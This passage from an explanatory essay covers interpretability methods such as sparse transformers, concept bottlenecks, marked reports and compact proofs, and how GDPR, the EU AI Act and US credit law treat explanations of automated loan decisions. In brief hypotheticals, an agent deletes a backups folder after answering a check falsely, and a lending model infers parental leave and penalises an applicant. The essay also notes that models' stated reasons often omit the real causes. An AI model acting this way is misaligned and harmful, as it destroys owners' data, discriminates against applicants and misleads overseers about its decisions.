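Readers can check the explanation the same way, and it contains mistakes. It puts former smokers' risk 15–25% above that of people who never smoked, but the coefficients printed beside it give 8–9%. It also has diabetes roughly doubling the risk of a 40-year-old woman, whereas the coefficients multiply it by about 2.5. Merry and colleagues used an AI tool for the first draft and then checked it by hand. Readers can find these errors with simple arithmetic, without the interventions that a language model would require.

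Even a perfect explanation of how PREDICT calculates a patient's score would not explain what causes heart disease. At average blood pressure, taking blood pressure medication multiplies the estimated risk by 1.34 for men and 1.40 for women, because doctors prescribe it to people who are already at higher risk. A patient who stopped taking the tablets to improve the score would therefore be making a mistake.

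### Language models with most weights set to zero

For tasks that need a language model, the model would have to be readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build such a model in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

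They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough that Gao and colleagues could draw all of it. In the first layer, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

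Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. A nested list has two opening brackets, so after 8 tokens the average is 2/8 = 0.25, and the model correctly closes both. After 40 tokens the average is only 0.05, so the model would wrongly close just one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model. They could also cause an error by putting an extra opening bracket in a comment. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they had learned something similar.

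This is about as close as anyone has come to reading a language model's mechanism directly, but a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading ones. Each circuit they interpreted by hand took about a day, and in harder tasks some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports, however, that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

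Sparse models might also help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. The same method had a weaker effect on a different task. Such an explanation would again describe a stand-in for the ordinary model, so it would need the same tests as an attribution graph.

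### Forcing a decision through named concepts

A less ambitious design is the *concept bottleneck model*, in which one part of the network computes values for a fixed list of named concepts and a second part makes the decision from those values alone. Belay (2026) points out in *Towards Computational Provenance* that researchers can inspect the values, change them and measure the effect. But they can't see how the first part arrived at the values.

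The values can also carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a lending model must express "stable income" as a number between 0 and 1. It could learn to give 0.91 to applicants with stable incomes from one district and 0.93 to those from another. A reader would take both to mean "yes". But if the second part computes 100 × (value − 0.92), it gets −1 for the first district and +1 for the second, so the decision depends on where applicants live.

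Rounding every value to 0 or 1 closes this channel. But if the list also includes a concept that hardly matters, such as "owns a car", the network could use it to encode the district. Comparing the concepts with correct labels during training makes this harder.

Information can also bypass the concepts. The residual stream runs past every layer of a transformer, so later layers may ignore a readable component that someone has added. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, found this after replacing attention heads in a tiny transformer with short, readable programs. Retraining restored the network's performance, but the network had learned to do the task without the programs. A model the size of GPT-2 Small could bypass two important heads without any retraining. With both switched off, it still chose the right closing quotation mark for 1,256 of 1,280 prompts.

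A developer could put a bottleneck around an agent instead of inside it. Before deleting anything, the agent would have to answer yes or no to questions such as "Does this folder contain backups?", and an ordinary program would use the answers to decide whether to allow the deletion. The owner could see exactly why the program allowed it, provided the agent had no other way to delete files. If the agent had wrongly answered "no" about a folder of backups, the owner would still have to find out why.

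### A mark in the text that reveals the path

Belay built two small models with no way around the bottleneck, then tested whether their output could reveal what had happened inside. Each model receives four numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, from 0 to 15, and has to compute

$$z_2 = (a + b + c) \bmod 16, \qquad z_3 = (5z_2 + d) \bmod 16, \qquad y = z_3 \bmod 8$$

where "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16. The part that computes $z_3$ receives only $z_2$ and $d$, and the part that gives the answer $y$ receives only $z_3$. Both $z_2$ and $z_3$ are a choice of one value out of 16, so neither can carry extra information in its decimals.

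The experiment has four steps:

1. **Run the model normally.** For the input 1, 1, 2, 1, it gets $z_2 = 4$, then $z_3 = 21 \bmod 16 = 5$, and answers 5.
2. **Run it again with 8 added to $z_2$.** Now $z_2$ is 12, and the network itself computes $z_3 = 61 \bmod 16 = 13$. The answer is still 5, because 13 also leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8.
3. **Record the states.** Software attached to the model logs $z_2$ and $z_3$ and adds a code made with a secret key, so that a checker can detect any later change to the log.
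4. **Mark the text.** A separate text generator writes short reports with 24 places where it can choose among eight interchangeable words, such as "thus" and "therefore". At each place, the recorded value of $z_2$ makes four of the eight slightly more likely. A detector compares the words with the patterns for all 16 possible values.

Suppose 12 of a report's 24 words would match the right pattern by chance, and the mark raises this to an average of 15. One report wouldn't prove much, but each run produces eight. Over those 192 words, we would expect about 120 matches with the mark and 96 without it.

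One model was a simple feed-forward network with 12,648 parameters, and the other was a transformer with 546,088. Both passed all 128 matched pairs in a public test and all 128 in a second set that Belay had sealed before training. A pair passed only if its two runs took different paths to the same answer and the detector identified the right $z_2$ for each.

The whole task has only 65,536 possible inputs, and the architecture guaranteed in advance that $z_2$ would matter. The mark also comes from the signed record rather than directly from the network, so it is only as trustworthy as the software that made the record. Belay acknowledges that a stored record would be simpler and stronger evidence. Unlike a stored record, the mark stays with the text when someone copies it, but Belay didn't test whether it survives editing or paraphrasing.

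Without the forced path, there was nothing suitable to record. Belay trained three transformers on the answers alone, and all three learned the task perfectly. In the one Belay examined, simple classifiers applied at 20 places in the network recovered $z_2$ at most 24% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. The network didn't need to compute the full value of $z_2$, because the answer depends only on its remainder after division by 8. But the classifiers recovered even that remainder only 46% of the time at best.

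### Using an explanation in a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of a model to prove something about its performance, without changing the model. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

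The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.44. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 45, the 50 gets $3.44^5 \approx 480$ times as much attention as the 45.

A *compact proof* turns such an explanation into a guarantee. It consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on the model's true accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound always holds. For any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the program has to use the worst case.

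| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one step that relies on some quantities hardly varying | 34.9% | 2 million |

The first proof doesn't use an explanation of the network. The second shows that, for this kind of network, checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough to cover the rest. The third also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It is 16 times shorter than the second but gives a much weaker guarantee, because the explanation is only approximately true.

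This makes the guarantee a measure of the explanation's quality, since a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher when the model's attention followed the size of the numbers more closely. The test is also hard to pass with a misleading explanation. The guarantee holds whether or not the explanation is right, but a wrong explanation would tend to give a poor guarantee.

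The approach struggles with errors that have no pattern. Suppose 10,000 unexplained parts of a network each change a score by up to 0.01. If the changes are unrelated, they will mostly cancel and typically add up to 1 or less. A proof has to allow for the case where they all push the score in the same direction, for a total of 100. If the right answer leads by 5 points, the model is safe in practice, but the proof can't show it. Larger networks have more parts and layers across which these errors can build up. Gross and colleagues ran into the problem even in their one-layer model. When they simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors cancel. They suggest, as one option, estimating what typically happens, though such estimates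 would no longer be proofs.

### Proofs since then

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied compact proofs to small networks that had learned to combine operations such as rearrangements of five objects. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to their actual accuracy. The paper's explanation of the networks also gave better guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did, so compact proofs can help researchers choose between competing explanations.

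Somani's circuit for closing quotation marks comes from a much larger model, about the size of GPT-2 Small. Somani removed the model's rescaling steps, which complicate proofs, and then searched it for exact circuits. Small circuits kept failing on one or a few new prompts, and for a similar task with brackets, only a circuit that kept all 144 heads was exact. Somani therefore replaced attention heads with programs and froze everything else, so that further training couldn't create a new path around the programs.

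The resulting circuit has three connections. For a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, Somani proved that the circuit always picks the right mark, that each connection is necessary for some prompts, and that small changes to its final activations don't affect the choice. The proof took 67 seconds. It covers only the altered model on those prompts, and there is a counterexample just outside the list. The older detour also remains in the full model, so the proof doesn't show that the model relies on this circuit alone.

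Two papers from September 2026 try to prove that a finding holds for inputs close to the one studied. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for attention in up to four layers of an artificial transformer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examine the readable stand-ins used for tracing. They calculate the largest possible difference between a stand-in and the part of the model it imitates, across all versions of a sentence made by replacing words with synonyms. In GPT-2, these differences grew in later layers.

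Training one stand-in with this limit in mind reduced the provable worst case by about 90%, but of the 20 features most active on the original sentence, only two or three were guaranteed to stay among the top 20. Ladner and Althoff think the model itself causes most of this instability, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next token 21% of the time. They also had to check one layer at a time, because current methods can't follow a set of inputs through a whole language model.

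For the deleted backups, it isn't clear what one would prove. The owner might want a guarantee that the agent would have kept the folder whenever the notes contained an instruction to keep it. Someone would first have to define what counts as such an instruction, and a list of synonyms won't cover every way of phrasing it. The owner can test any particular wording without a proof, by rerunning the agent.

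## Would such an explanation satisfy a legal right to one?

The owner of the deleted backups probably has no legal right to an explanation, because the main laws concern decisions about people, such as whether to lend someone money. A rejected loan applicant may have rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's AI Act or US credit law. None of the three requires a structural explanation, but the GDPR and US credit law require the reasons given to be the real ones.

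### EU data protection law

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision, even if another company makes the final decision, when that company "draws strongly" on the score.

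Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

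A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data the agency had used about CK, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule.

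That would have been close to a structural explanation, but the Court of Justice asked for something simpler. CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. However complex the calculation, she had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

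The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. If the real assessment differed from the favourable score that CK received, the agency has to explain how it reached the real one. A convincing but invented reason would not comply. The Vienna court had asked whether the agency must give CK enough information to check the explanation herself, but the ruling doesn't require that.

Companies can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal one, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access to trade secrets.

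These rules may change. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament when Kowalski (2026) wrote *AI Act* in August.

### The AI Act

The right in the AI Act is newer, and it is broader in one respect because it also covers cases where a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* lets people ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

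The right applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR would probably govern a fully automated refusal of credit.

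Article 86 doesn't mention accuracy, but it seems to imply some faithfulness, because an explanation that named the wrong main elements would hardly be meaningful. Only a court can settle how much faithfulness it requires. The article clearly doesn't require an account of the model's internal steps, since it asks for the system's role in the decision, and "it recommended refusal" describes that role.

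It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the amendment passed in July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not list Article 86 among the rules it postponed. But it postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit.

The amended Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that introduced a model in early 2027 and never significantly changed its design might therefore never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation.

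High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must support identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring after the system goes on sale, and monitoring by deployers. The list doesn't include explaining individual decisions, so a system could presumably comply by recording only inputs and outputs. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

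### US credit law

A US lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, even if the applicant doesn't ask. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them.

A lender's reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. As America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out, the lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or qualifying score.

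The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says in its official commentary on these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender marks people down for the age of their car, it has to say so, even if the connection with repaying a loan is obscure. But the CFPB expressly doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the period was too short. US law therefore requires a faithful summary, but not a description of the mechanism.

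Even a faithful summary depends on how the lender selects the reasons. The commentary accepts at least two methods for scoring systems. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants. In this invented example, they disagree about the main reason:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
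|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The first method puts the applicant 10 points short on debts and 5 on residence, so debts come first. The second puts the applicant 12 points short on debts and 15 on residence, so residence comes first. Analysts who trace the same model by different methods can disagree similarly. The lender could list both factors here, but a model may use hundreds, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

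These methods also assume that each factor has its own points. A language model doesn't assign any, so the lender would have to measure each factor's influence some other way, for example by changing the factor and running the model again.

The CFPB once gave more explicit guidance on AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. In a later circular, the CFPB told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample checklist if those weren't the real reasons. It withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give accurate reasons, which comes from the underlying rules, and the commentary contains no exception for complex models.

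### A loan refused by a language model

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer "approve" or "refuse" and acts on the answer automatically. One applicant, Anna, earns €2,900 a month and pays €900 a month on other debts. Her form also shows a 14-month gap in employment that ended a year ago. The model answers "refuse".

To find out why, the bank reruns the model with altered forms. With repayments of €600, it approves the loan. It also approves if the gap is missing. If Anna has lived at her address for five years instead of one, it still refuses. The bank could then write these answers:

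| Law | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| GDPR | "A language model decided your application using your income, debts and employment history. Your repayments and a recent gap in employment counted against you. It would have approved the loan if you repaid €600 a month, or if there had been no gap." |
| AI Act, if a loan officer had the last word | "A language model recommended refusal, and a loan officer agreed. The main elements were your repayments and the gap in your employment." |
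| US credit law | "Existing repayments; employment history." |

The bank can write all of these even if it rents the model from another company and can't look inside it. But it shouldn't just ask the model for its reasons and forward the reply, since such explanations often leave out what changed the answer.

Now suppose that researchers with full access trace the refusal and confirm the trace by intervening on the model. Positive numbers push towards "refuse":

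| Path through the model | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Repayments are high for this income → loan is hard to afford | +2.0 |
| Gap in employment → parental leave → may stop working again | +1.5 |
| Steady current income → can repay | −2.5 |
| Total | +1.0 |

Without the gap, the total would be −0.5 and the model would approve, as it did in the rerun. The trace therefore agrees with the bank's letters. But it also shows that the model inferred Anna had been on parental leave and counted this against her, although her form doesn't mention a child.

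In the United States, "employment history" would probably still be an adequate reason, because the lender doesn't have to say why a factor counted. But why it counted could decide a discrimination case. A federal notice on Justia (2024) lists sex and marital status among the grounds on which lenders may not discriminate. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, since 21 July 2026 the main regulation no longer recognises claims based on a policy's unequal effects on different groups.

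A lender that marks down every gap may therefore be safe under that regulation, even if more women than men have gaps. A lender whose model marks down gaps because it treats them as maternity leave would be in a weaker position, but both lenders would send the same notice.

Under the GDPR, Anna could argue that the guess was one of the principles "actually applied". The bank could reply that its letter contains two counterfactuals, a form of explanation the Court was prepared to accept.

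Sending Anna the full attribution graph wouldn't satisfy the GDPR either, because it would be the kind of detailed description that the Court found insufficient. But the bank could use the graph to write a better letter: "The model treated the gap in your employment as parental leave and counted it as a sign that you might stop working again." This letter would be as easy to read as the original and would give her much more to contest.

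Someone who already suspected the guess could also confirm it without tracing anything, by changing Anna's name to a man's or stating that the gap was for military service.

### What do affected people need?

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that counterfactuals serve people like Anna better than an account of the model's internal logic. The Court's rejection of formulas and the CFPB's advice to keep the list of reasons short both support this view. A right to an explanation of the mechanism might also be hard to use. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a law journal article, reports that some scholars doubt such rights work in practice, partly because it is difficult to explain what an algorithm does in terms people understand.

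The Vienna court, however, worried that a right to an explanation nobody can check would be "meaningless and useless", because any company could then supply false information. CK's experience shows that the worry is realistic. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively.

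The objection is good, but it is a stronger reason to check explanations than to base them on circuits. Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual, while checking a circuit requires access to the weights and specialist work.

A true counterfactual can still mislead if the bank chooses which one to disclose. The bank could tell Anna about her repayments and leave out the gap. US law forbids leaving out a principal reason, but an applicant who sees only the letter cannot tell that one is missing.

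Applicants therefore mostly need a short, true reason and an independent body that can test it. A traced circuit would be more useful to that body than to the applicant, particularly when the body suspects discrimination that simply rerunning the decision hasn't revealed. EU law provides some of the necessary access by letting data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their tasks, including material that a company considers secret.

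The amended AI Act also allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to order companies to give access to their AI systems, explain them and preserve data. Companies that supply false information can be fined. But this power covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. A bank that built its loan system on another company's model would generally answer to national authorities instead.
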